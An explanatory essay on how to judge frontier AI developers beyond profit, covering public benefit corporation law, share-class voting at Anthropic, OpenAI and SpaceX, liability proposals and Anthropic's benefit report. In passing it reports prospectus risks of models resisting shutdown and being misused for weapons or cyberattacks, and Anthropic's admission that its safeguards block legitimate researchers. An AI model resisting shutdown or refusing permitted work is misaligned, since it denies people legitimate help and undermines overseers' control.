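# Non-commercial criteria for judging organisations that seek to build advanced AI

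## The companies and the legal forms they use

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory inside Google; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and has since merged into his rocket company SpaceX. Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China build competing models. Nearly all are businesses, and some have grown fast. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock market. OpenAI, which has not yet held one, lost $39 billion in 2025, as Marketplace reported in *OpenAI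 delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026).

Investors can judge a company on figures like these, but the developers' own descriptions of their product give a reason to ask for more. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. Nearly a third of it deals with risks. These include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist being shut down, and criminals using the models for weapons or cyberattacks, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies normally list many risks in these filings because doing so helps protect them if buyers later sue, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But most of the people who would suffer from the catastrophes it describes own no Anthropic shares, and their losses would not appear in the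 company's accounts.

Anthropic also states a public aim, the benefit of humanity, which it calls its "Company Purpose". *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical Los Angeles Times column, counted 42 uses of the term and pointed to the sentence in which the company declines to assure anyone that it will achieve the purpose. How much such a statement binds anyone depends first on the company's legal form and on who holds the votes.

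### Owners, directors and votes

A company divides its ownership into shares. Shareholders, or stockholders in American usage, gain when the shares rise in value or pay a dividend, but they do not run the business. They elect a board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Courts give directors considerable discretion, and a board may spend heavily on safety if it can connect the spending to the company's long-run value. Its legal position is weaker if it knowingly gives up value to benefit outsiders.

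In the simplest case, each share carries one vote, but many technology companies issue classes of shares with different voting power. Under SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public buys Class A shares with one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 90, with one vote each, the founder can outvote the public by 100 to 90. According to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*, Musk was to hold 85% of SpaceX's votes after the listing.

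Anthropic went further and separated votes from ownership almost entirely. It has five classes of common stock and sells only one of them to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out the rights of each:

- Class A, the public's shares, carries one vote per share and a claim on the company's value.
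- Class F is a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company of their own. It has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on the company's value.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, and lets it elect a majority of the board.
- Class N is mainly for business partners and has no general vote.
- Class E gives employees other than the co-founders a vote on a few matters and no economic rights.

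The founders also own Class A shares, and their combined stake is about 10% of the company. Their majority does not depend on that stake, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the vote even if Anthropic issues more Class A stock, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Class A holders together have the remaining 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so outside investors cannot win an ordinary vote against the founders however many shares they buy.

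### Corporation, nonprofit, public benefit corporation

Frontier developers in the United States have used three legal forms. One is the ordinary corporation, which exists to do business for its stockholders, within the law. It may announce any mission, but the announcement does not by itself change what its directors owe or to whom.

A nonprofit has no owners. It can charge for services and run a surplus, but it must put the money towards its stated purpose and cannot pay it out to founders or backers. American charities also get tax relief, and state attorneys general supervise how they use their assets. Training leading models costs billions, and a nonprofit finds it harder to raise that money because it has no shares to sell. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital, with a limit on what investors could earn. In October 2025 it removed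 the limit and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the corporation's shares at that point and appoints its whole board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) lies between the two in purpose, though in law it is a for-profit company. It has stockholders, can pay dividends, can list on a stock exchange and pays tax like any other corporation. But its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, names a public benefit, and its directors have a different duty.

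### What a Delaware PBC must do

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both PBCs under the law of Delaware, the state where many large American companies incorporate. The subchapter of the Delaware Code on *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to manage the company in a way that balances three things:

1. the stockholders' financial interests;
2. the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct;
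3. the specific public benefit named in its certificate.

For Anthropic the third item is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Suppose a PBC has a profitable new model ready, but its testers suspect it could help someone build a weapon. The directors of an ordinary corporation could delay the release, but they would want to defend the delay as good for the company, perhaps because a disaster would ruin it. The directors of a PBC can count the danger to outsiders as a reason in itself. In a filing, Anthropic warns investors that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests over any time span, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

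The same directors could also release the model. The statute does not rank or weight the three interests, and no rule puts safety first. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict of interest. Directors owe no duty to the people whose interests they must weigh, so people the company harms cannot sue under the balancing rule, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can.

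The reporting rules are light too. A PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. Publishing the statement and getting certified by an outside body are both optional. The benefit can be modest, such as a positive artistic or religious effect on one category of people. Delaware does not require a PBC to give up any particular share of its profit or to have a mission guardian, meaning a person or body, not chosen by investors, with power to put the mission above their returns. A PBC can also turn back into an ordinary corporation through the normal procedure for amending its certificate.

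OpenAI is therefore a little generous when it writes that a PBC "is required to advance its stated mission" and that the structure ensures that mission and commercial success advance together. The law requires directors to balance the mission against other interests, which presupposes that these can conflict, and a board that sometimes put other interests first could still comply. The form legally protects directors who want to forgo profit but puts little pressure on those who don't. Any stronger constraint at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the bodies they added to the form, the Foundation and the Trust.

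### The main developers in December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock-market debut. Reports of its value differ because they use different share prices and share counts. The figure of about $2 trillion in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) is based on the first trades, at $111.50. The shares closed that day at $97.17. At that price the company was worth about $1.3 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or $1.8 trillion including those that employees and others have rights to receive, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Gulf News puts the larger figure at $1.75 trillion.

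No listed PBC had come near this size. The next largest is Veeva Systems, a software maker. Just before the listing, the Indian newspaper DT Next reported that Anthropic, with an expected value of $1.4 trillion, would be worth about 30 times as much, which implies roughly $47 billion for Veeva. The record of smaller listed PBCs is therefore limited evidence of how the legal form will work under the pressure now on Anthropic.

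Anthropic was the first company to list whose main business is building leading AI models. Several outlets called it the first frontier AI company to list, but Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have had public shareholders for years, and SpaceX, which already included xAI, listed in June 2026. OpenAI remains unlisted. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected date of its listing.

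| Developer | Legal form | Ultimate control | Stock-market status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | Unlisted; IPO expected in first half of 2027 |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors; founders hold 50.1% of most other votes | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes (2025) | Alphabet listed on Nasdaq |
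| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of votes (2025) | Listed on Nasdaq |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation | Elon Musk, with about 85% of votes | SpaceX listed since June 2026 |
| Mistral | French private company | Founders and private investors (2025) | Unlisted (2025) |
| DeepSeek | Chinese private company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng (2025) | Unlisted (2025) |
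| Alibaba | Ordinary company, incorporated in the Cayman Islands | A partnership of senior managers can nominate most of the board (2025) | Listed in New York and Hong Kong |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | US nonprofit | Its own board | No shares to list |

For comparison, the table includes Ai2, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle. It publishes open models that are well below the frontier, and no nonprofit without a commercial arm is known to compete at the frontier.

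xAI's route shows that a public-benefit form need not last. A July 2025 survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, described xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation with the purpose of advancing scientific discovery. Early in 2026 Musk combined it with SpaceX, which has no such status.

The column on control also shows that public shareholders cannot outvote the founders at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. Such arrangements limit shareholders' power to influence strategy or challenge managers, as CNA noted in *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Anthropic and SpaceX also qualify as "controlled companies", Nasdaq's term for firms in which one holder has most of the votes for directors, and Nasdaq excuses such firms from some of its rules. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the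 committee that nominates directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A founder with a secure majority can choose whether to put safety ahead of profit.

### Commercial and non-commercial criteria

Commercial criteria, usually profit, growth and share value, measure how well a firm serves its owners within the law. They are not always simple to apply. Anthropic recorded a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that came from revaluing notes and similar instruments as the company's value rose, and thezvi counts the business as profitable. Still, auditors and investors have established methods for debating such figures.

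Non-commercial criteria cover how an organisation serves or endangers people other than its owners, and who can hold it accountable for those effects.

Structural criteria concern how an organisation is set up. One example is whether anyone not chosen by investors can appoint and remove directors. Anthropic and OpenAI meet this criterion, but SpaceX does not. Outsiders can check this in public documents before anything has gone wrong, though those who hold this power may never use it.

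Conduct criteria look at what the organisation does, such as whether it accepts a commercial cost for a safety reason it has announced. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would not rush to go public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay that followed is consistent with that promise, but weak investor demand could also explain it. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had cut its private fundraising targets after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. To credit the company with restraint, an observer would need to know what decisions it was waiting to make and whether it made them.

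Outcome criteria measure results, such as how much damage criminals have done with a developer's models. They come closest to what the public cares about, but they are also the slowest to apply. By the time anyone could measure a harm on the scale that Anthropic describes in its prospectus, it would be too late to use the result.

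## Should AI developers be judged as ordinary businesses?

Not everyone accepts that outsiders should apply such criteria to a private company. On one common view, a firm that makes money, keeps the law and compensates the people it injures has done all that anyone can ask, and a maker of AI models is no different from a maker of cars. The argument for asking more has four steps:

1. An advanced AI system could do more harm than its developer could ever pay for.
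2. Laws and liability rules arrive later than the technology.
3. Developers gain trust, staff and political goodwill by claiming a public mission.
4. So profit within the law is not a sufficient test of how well a developer has behaved.

The points about harm and laws arriving late apply to any developer of dangerous systems, but the point about missions applies only to developers that claim to have one.

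### Harm beyond what a company can pay

When a factory poisons a river, the harm to people downstream is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Liability law makes the factory pay for the harm, which gives it a commercial reason to be careful. But that incentive is limited by the value of the business. Shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested, so a company that owes more than it is worth goes bankrupt and its victims bear the rest of the cost.

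Anthropic is rich by ordinary standards. It held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and its share sale has since brought in $81.3 billion more. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, by Zvi Mowshowitz's count on his blog thezvi. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, and would be worth much less after a disaster that people blamed on it.

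Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would earn such a company $5 billion but carried a one in 1,000 chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, four times what the company would earn. But the owners can lose at most $1.3 trillion, so their expected loss is $1.3 billion, and they would still gain on average from the release even if courts worked perfectly.

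Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that safety and sales go together. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he says that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that the company's commercial success follows from building them. This is convincing for everyday failures, since customers will leave if a model deletes their files. It is less convincing when the customer gets what he wants but someone else is harmed, as when a criminal uses a capable model to break into a hospital's computers. Sales figures also won't reflect a danger that appears once in 1,000 releases until after it has occurred.

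Insurance could close part of the gap, because an insurer would charge a reckless developer more before anything went wrong. Lydia Nottingham's *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* discusses a proposal that developers buy such cover out of their profits. A reader's comment under the essay objects that the largest insurers don't want to cover a risk that could produce enormous claims everywhere at once. Courts could instead add heavy damages when a small accident exposed a fault that might have caused a large one. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had money, provided that a small accident happened before a large one.

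### Law that arrives late

Governments need time to draft, vet and introduce a regulation. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a system relying only on ordinary regulation will fall behind if AI moves quickly through the range of human ability and beyond. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at about the human level or above.) He compares the people running a developer to field commanders, who cannot wait for a new regulatory code before each decision. The faster events move, the more depends on the values and competence of the developer's leaders.

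Some duties are also hard to write into law, however much time lawmakers have. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives the example of a rule that companies treat their workers with dignity.

The economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued in *A Friedman doctrine* that people who said social problems were too urgent to wait for politics had failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens, and were trying to get by undemocratic means what they could not get by democratic ones. Leo Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, warns in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* against treating AI as so novel that old legal principles no longer work. He notes that societies have long experience of companies selling new and harmful technologies, including tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol.

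But that experience is not very comforting. He observes that shareholders in such companies often profited, while the companies never fully compensated society for the harm they caused. He adds that the technology industry, like others, spends heavily to persuade officials to adopt the rules it prefers. This also weakens the appeal to democracy, because a company that has lobbied against a safety rule cannot cite the rule's absence as proof that its conduct is acceptable.

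### What a mission earns

In its prospectus, Anthropic promises a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Such claims can be worth money because a developer with a mission can offer researchers something besides pay. Nottingham guesses that fewer than 100 people have the skill to lead the most advanced research, and that many of them will not simply join whoever pays most.

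A developer with a mission may also get a friendlier hearing from lawmakers. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers hire policy staff from safety nonprofits, and that officials then treat as expert advice what they would recognise as lobbying in any other industry. The word "labs" may help too. In *Stop calling them labs*, Sawyer argues that it makes profit-seeking corporations sound like harmless groups advancing human knowledge. Some readers defended the word as a way to distinguish companies that train large models from the many that only build on them, and one thought it suggested mad scientists. None of these writers measured how much trust or goodwill a mission brings, so its value is plausible but unproven.

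A mission can also put people off. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance profit against a public benefit could lead some investors to value the shares less. The share sale still attracted buyers. Other people do not believe in the mission. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), but the mission deceives nobody if everyone treats it as advertising.

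But although the company declines in its prospectus to promise investors that it will achieve its purpose, a researcher choosing between job offers mostly hears about the purpose. Friedman thought that companies often used social responsibility to disguise self-interest. He was not very indignant about this, but he admired owners who rejected the practice as close to fraud, and his own rules for business forbid deception. Even by his standards, then, people may hold a company to a promise it has used to gain something from them.

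### Why lawful profit is not enough

Profit and legal compliance are not enough to judge an AI developer by. A company could meet both criteria and still expose strangers to a risk of harm that it could not pay for and that no legislature had yet considered. It could do so while recruiting staff on a promise to protect them from that harm.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge a danger in judging companies by more than profit. Ethical aims are hard to quantify, and managers could serve themselves while claiming to serve a cause. Profit at least gives owners a figure to judge managers by. This is a good reason not to let managers choose their own criteria and assess themselves, but a weaker objection to criteria that outsiders can check, such as whether a company ran the safety test it had announced.

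The conclusion is also modest, because it keeps profit as one of the criteria. A developer with no income could not pay for safety research or for the damage it caused.

### The case for profit within the rules

Friedman argues that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and must run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the basic rules of society, both law and "ethical custom". If the executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify, the money comes from stockholders, from customers who pay higher prices, or from employees who earn less. He has in effect taxed these people and decided how to spend the proceeds, though no voter gave him that power. He is also unlikely to know how to cure inflation or poverty, since nobody chose him for that, and the stockholders may well dismiss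 him for trying.

Much of Friedman's argument leaves room for a company like Anthropic, because he allows for owners who want something besides money. People may set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and its manager's job is then to serve that purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI each state a public benefit that investors can read about before they buy, so directors who give up some profit for it are not taxing investors without warning. On this reasoning, investors who cared about the purpose could also complain if directors neglected it. A public benefit corporation is a harder case than a hospital, though, because its owners also expect a return and have never agreed how much of it to give up.

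Zingales argues in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later* that Friedman's argument also depends on competition. He cites a passage from Friedman's 1962 book, *Capitalism and Freedom*, which says that a firm in a competitive market has too little power for anyone to assign it a social responsibility, but that it is easy to argue that a monopolist should use its power for more than its own gain. Friedman still did not support the wider criteria, and in 1970 he repeated the book's verdict that social responsibility was a "fundamentally subversive doctrine". Several companies also compete at the frontier of AI, so the point about monopolists may not apply to them. But competition protects customers, who can go elsewhere, and not other people whom a model endangers. A race between developers may put those people in more danger.

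A follower of Friedman could reply that companies should make money and leave individuals and governments to deal with the harm. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, since shareholders can give away $1 million just as well as the company can. But the argument fails when the profit and the damage are inseparable. For shareholders who worry about mass shootings, a shop that never sells high-capacity gun magazines is better than one that sells them and hands shareholders the profit to spend on gun control.

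In Hart and Zingales' model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one that earns more but does damage *d* to other people. Each person gives that damage a weight λ, from 0 for no concern to 1 for as much concern as for their own money. A founder who has to choose prefers the clean action if

λ > (profit from dirty action − profit from clean action) / *d*

Suppose a hasty release would earn $10 billion and a careful one $8 billion, but the hasty release would do $5 billion of expected damage to other people. Choosing care gives up $2 billion to prevent $5 billion of damage, so a founder who values a stranger's dollar at more than 40 cents will choose it. If the expected damage is $500 billion, the threshold falls to 0.4 cents, and hardly anyone cares so little about others that they would still choose haste. A company that maximised its market value would choose the hasty release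 in both cases.

In Hart and Zingales's model, share prices would not reflect the harm a company does, because people consider harm only when they feel responsible for the decision. They will pay full price for shares in a harmful company that someone else controls. Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on company policy. But at Anthropic the founders' majority would decide most such votes, and at any company the people at risk may own no shares.

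### Whether competition leaves any choice

The 2024 forum essay predicts that a developer that cares about safety will have to behave like one that cares only about profit, or lose its place at the frontier. Training the best models takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and investors can finance. The essay argues that they will not spend billions on a developer that might hold back a profitable model for reasons beyond its legal liability, because they could fund a less scrupulous rival instead. It concludes that the public should focus less on company structures and voluntary safety policies, and more on legislation. It makes an exception for technical safety research, which often improves the product as well.

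Its main evidence is the failed attempt by OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft, which supplied the company with money and computing power, got him reinstated within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, draws the related lesson that although OpenAI and Anthropic limited ordinary shareholders' power to protect their missions, employees and suppliers with a stake in future profits can push just as hard for profit.

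In *AI companies are just companies*, an April 2026 column in the Financial Times, Robert Armstrong agrees about the incentives. He writes that companies will choose profit every time it conflicts with their principles. He believes Amodei is sincere when he talks about avoiding disaster, but calls such statements "just noise" because investors will sack a chief executive whose caution displeases them.

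Competition seems to leave AI developers some freedom to put other goals ahead of profit, but nobody has shown how much. Investors put money into OpenAI while it capped their returns, though it later removed the cap. Anthropic warned investors that it might act against their financial interests, and they bought shares anyway, without getting enough votes to remove its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But in a review of Anthropic's prospectus on his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz found that the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would slow development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI came to help build better AI. The best evidence of freedom from commercial pressure would be a developer that gave up a large sum for safety, against its investors' wishes, and stayed at the frontier.

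Even if the prediction is correct, it does not settle how to judge these companies. If protecting strangers put every developer at a commercial disadvantage, and all of them stopped doing it, each would still have left strangers unprotected. The prediction is relevant to where campaigners should spend their time, which is the essay's main subject.

### Rules from outside the company

Strine puts external regulation first because he expects little of people competing for profit. He compares them to footballers in a badly refereed match, where by the second half even the cleanest players commit fouls to survive.

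He would begin with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if nobody can prove that it was careless. Later the law might allow a defence for companies with reliable evidence that their systems were safe. He thinks a company's ignorance of how its own AI works should be "the exact opposite of a defense". If the company could not pay, liability would pass up the chain of ownership, reaching individual investors if no company in the chain could pay. That would remove the limit on shareholders' losses and give them a reason to ask about safety. However, his examples are mostly biased lending, driverless cars and faked videos, and even the investors could not pay for a harm of $20 trillion.

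Strine thinks a company's inner workings still matter when it is regulated. He wants boards to have a committee that watches for harm from the company's main way of making money, and he wants employees to feel free to object. He would also restrict corporate political spending so that companies could not use it to weaken regulation.

Bostrom's "open global investment" model also relies on government rules, but combines them with international ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. In his example, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some 1,000, and a single foreign country might hold up to 20% of the company. The host government would set safety rules, could stop a product or halt development, and would promise not to seize the company. A public benefit corporation would fit the model because its directors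 have more scope to put ethics before profit.

He sees several advantages. Property law is old and well tested, whereas a new world body would take years to build. Rival countries that owned part of the leading project would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. A dangerous step would need the agreement of both the company and the government, which he regards as a kind of double veto. A project run by the United States government would have only one veto, and would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere.

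Bostrom supports the last point with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. An American state project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. He estimates that share ownership worldwide scores 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and he concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his plan.

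In *AI 132 part 2 actively making it worse*, Mowshowitz objects that Bostrom's model assumes the rule of law. A government's promise not to seize a very powerful company means little if nobody can enforce it. Anthropic's flotation exposes a different weakness. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, but a stock-market listing can spread one without the other. Investors in Anthropic could buy a share of its profits but not control of the company.

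### Liability or public-interest status

Nottingham compares two ways of treating AI developers. Governments could treat them as profit-maximising firms, make them pay for the harm they do, and subsidise innovation openly if they want more of it. Or governments could treat them as public-interest bodies and spare them expensive liability, on the grounds that developers keep only part of the value they create and so cannot afford to pay for all the damage they cause.

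Nottingham leans towards treating developers as ordinary businesses because this makes the costs explicit. If a government caps what a developer owes, the people who bear the remaining risk are subsidising it, but unlike with a grant, no budget records the amount. A developer with public-interest status could also "plead mission to dodge liability". However, she doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic maximise profit, and describes them as at most "mission-constrained profit-maximizers".

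That doubt need not affect what developers owe for accidents. The comment on her essay argues that someone has to bear the cost of an accident, and that a public benefit corporation is still a business with investors to satisfy. The commenter would be more open to shielding a true nonprofit, but an injured person needs the same compensation whatever the company's motives. A government can make a developer pay like any other firm, and the public can still expect the developer to keep its promises.

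### Two test cases

Two developers might sell equally capable models, run the same safety tests, lobby for the same laws and have the same record of accidents, but only one says it exists to benefit humanity. It deserves no extra credit, since its stated purpose has so far changed nothing. But if it used that purpose to hire people who would have refused to work for its rival, it has betrayed their trust in a way its rival has not.

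Critics should also scrutinise the rival, because its models are just as dangerous. Examining only the developer with a mission would give every company a reason to drop its mission and keep quiet. If the developer with a mission is a public benefit corporation, its directors also have more freedom to put outsiders' safety first in the next hard decision, even if that freedom has not mattered yet. An observer could give it some weight, but not much, because although the directors must balance outsiders' interests against profit, they can largely decide how much each counts.

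A founder might sincerely want to protect the public, have turned down large profits for safety, and hold a permanent majority of votes in a country with no AI laws. Armstrong's warning about investors would not apply, because investors could not remove this founder. The company would score very well on conduct alone.

Friedman's worry about an executive who acts as legislator, executive and jurist at once applies better to a founder who controls a frontier AI company than to an ordinary manager. Friedman did accept individual proprietors spending their own money on good causes, because he assumed they seldom had enough power to do others much harm. But the founder of such an AI company decides how much danger strangers will live with. Even a sincere founder can make mistakes, and an heir or buyer may not be as sincere. If nobody outside the company can stop a bad decision, the company already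 has a fault, however good its decisions have been.

### Judging a company and regulating it

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing judging a developer with regulating it. Judging a developer means forming an opinion of it, as a researcher does when deciding whether to work there. That opinion can rest on incomplete evidence and on matters no court could decide, such as whether the managers seem candid. Regulation forces a developer to act, so it requires rules that the company can know in advance and that apply equally to its rivals.

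| Source | How to judge a developer | How to regulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | By profit within law and custom, unless the owners chose another purpose | Through elected government, and sparingly |
| *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* | As a profit-seeker, whatever its structure | By laws that do not start from the companies' own proposals |
| Strine | By how it treats workers, customers and the public as well as by profit | By strict liability at first, reaching owners if necessary |
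| Bostrom | By how widely it shares ownership and how well it governs itself | By government rules, including power to halt unsafe work |
| Nottingham | Undecided on whether it should maximise profit | Leans towards full liability with open subsidies |

None of the five would rely on a company's conscience to protect the public. Friedman's point about taxation concerns who has the authority to impose costs on other people, so someone can accept it completely and still think a particular release reckless. Similarly, a legislator could apply identical liability rules to every developer while privately trusting some far more than others. If legislators confuse how far they trust a company with which rules should apply to it, they may give it a legal exemption because they think well of it, and the exemption would remain after the people who earned that trust had left.

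## Public benefit and how it could be measured

A company that promises to benefit humanity could mean any of four things:

1. It makes useful products.
2. It avoids harming people, including those who never buy from it.
3. It spreads the gains from its technology fairly.
4. It gives money to good causes.

Public benefit corporations in other industries have chosen different public benefits. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, the insurer Lemonade makes charitable giving a core feature of its product, while Warby Parker, which sells glasses, promises access to products that help people see.

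A company can do well on one measure of public benefit and badly on another. A drug maker may cure a disease but charge a price that only the rich can afford. Meta gives people free ways to keep in touch, but in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI's nonprofit reported $51 million in expenses in 2018 and only $3.3 million in 2019, the year the for-profit business began. In 2024, when ChatGPT was already famous, the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Anyone who judged OpenAI by its donations would have thought it was a minor charity. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told the outlet that people tend to ask where the money goes, but that whether the product serves humanity matters equally.

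### What the charters promise

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, as amended in May 2026, commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The mission in OpenAI Group's certificate, from October 2025, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", partly by doing AI research or paying others to do it. CNA quotes both certificates.

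The word "all" in OpenAI's purpose suggests a concern with how benefits are distributed, which Anthropic's wording lacks. Anthropic's "responsibly" is about conduct, so the company could breach its purpose by taking a reckless gamble, even if it paid off. But neither text has a number, a date or a list of beneficiaries. Anthropic's original 2021 wording was slightly more specific, referring to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026), but later versions dropped those adjectives. OpenAI's reference to research makes its purpose easier to satisfy, because an AI company does AI research anyway.

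### Anthropic's benefit report

Although Delaware does not require it to tell the public anything, Anthropic has published a report of about 20 pages and promises a new one each year. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five "pillars", or conditions that would amount to success, and closes with a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company defines each pillar on a companion web page, *Public Benefit Report* (2026):

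| Pillar | What success would mean | Kind of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm | Avoiding harm |
| AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | Developers everywhere work safely, under industry norms and regulation | Avoiding harm |
| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace | A political aim |
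| AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | Unprecedented growth lets every person pursue a good life | Useful products |
| AI's benefits are shared by everyone | Benefits and opportunities reach people everywhere | Fair distribution |

Anthropic does not claim to have met these goals. One of its team leads, Evan Hubinger, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Davis quotes this beside the report in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. The democracy pillar also shows that "the benefit of humanity" is contestable, since many people in China would not see an American lead in AI as a benefit to them.

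The results in the report's foreword vary in how much they prove. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day, and this before-and-after comparison measures something that Claude plausibly changed. In Burkina Faso, an aid team used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases and showed that only 1,762 of more than 6,000 women who came for prenatal care had given birth with a health worker present. Those figures measure the clinics' problems, and the benefit depends on what the aid team does next. Security staff used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, but finding these flaws protects people only once someone fixes them.

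In a passage that Davis reproduces, Anthropic also admits that its safeguards against misuse still block many legitimate researchers and that checking their credentials can take days or weeks. The admission makes the report more credible, though the company still chose what to include.

OpenAI is not known to have published a comparable report. It became a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025, so its first statement to stockholders, required every two years, is not due until October 2027. Its nonprofit files yearly tax returns, but Mittendorf warned that they are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its mission.

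### Whether such a purpose can fail

A purpose this open-ended gives critics little basis for showing that a company has failed to follow it. Anthropic could release a powerful model early, saying that patients and scientists will benefit sooner, or hold it back, saying that this protects the public, and either choice would fit its charter.

Public benefit is even harder to measure if a company counts its own growth as part of it. Anthropic has written that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most daily decisions and often reinforce each other, because sales pay for the leading models that its safety research needs. This is partly true, but if every sale helps humanity by funding safety research, revenue becomes a measure of public benefit and the criterion is no longer non-commercial.

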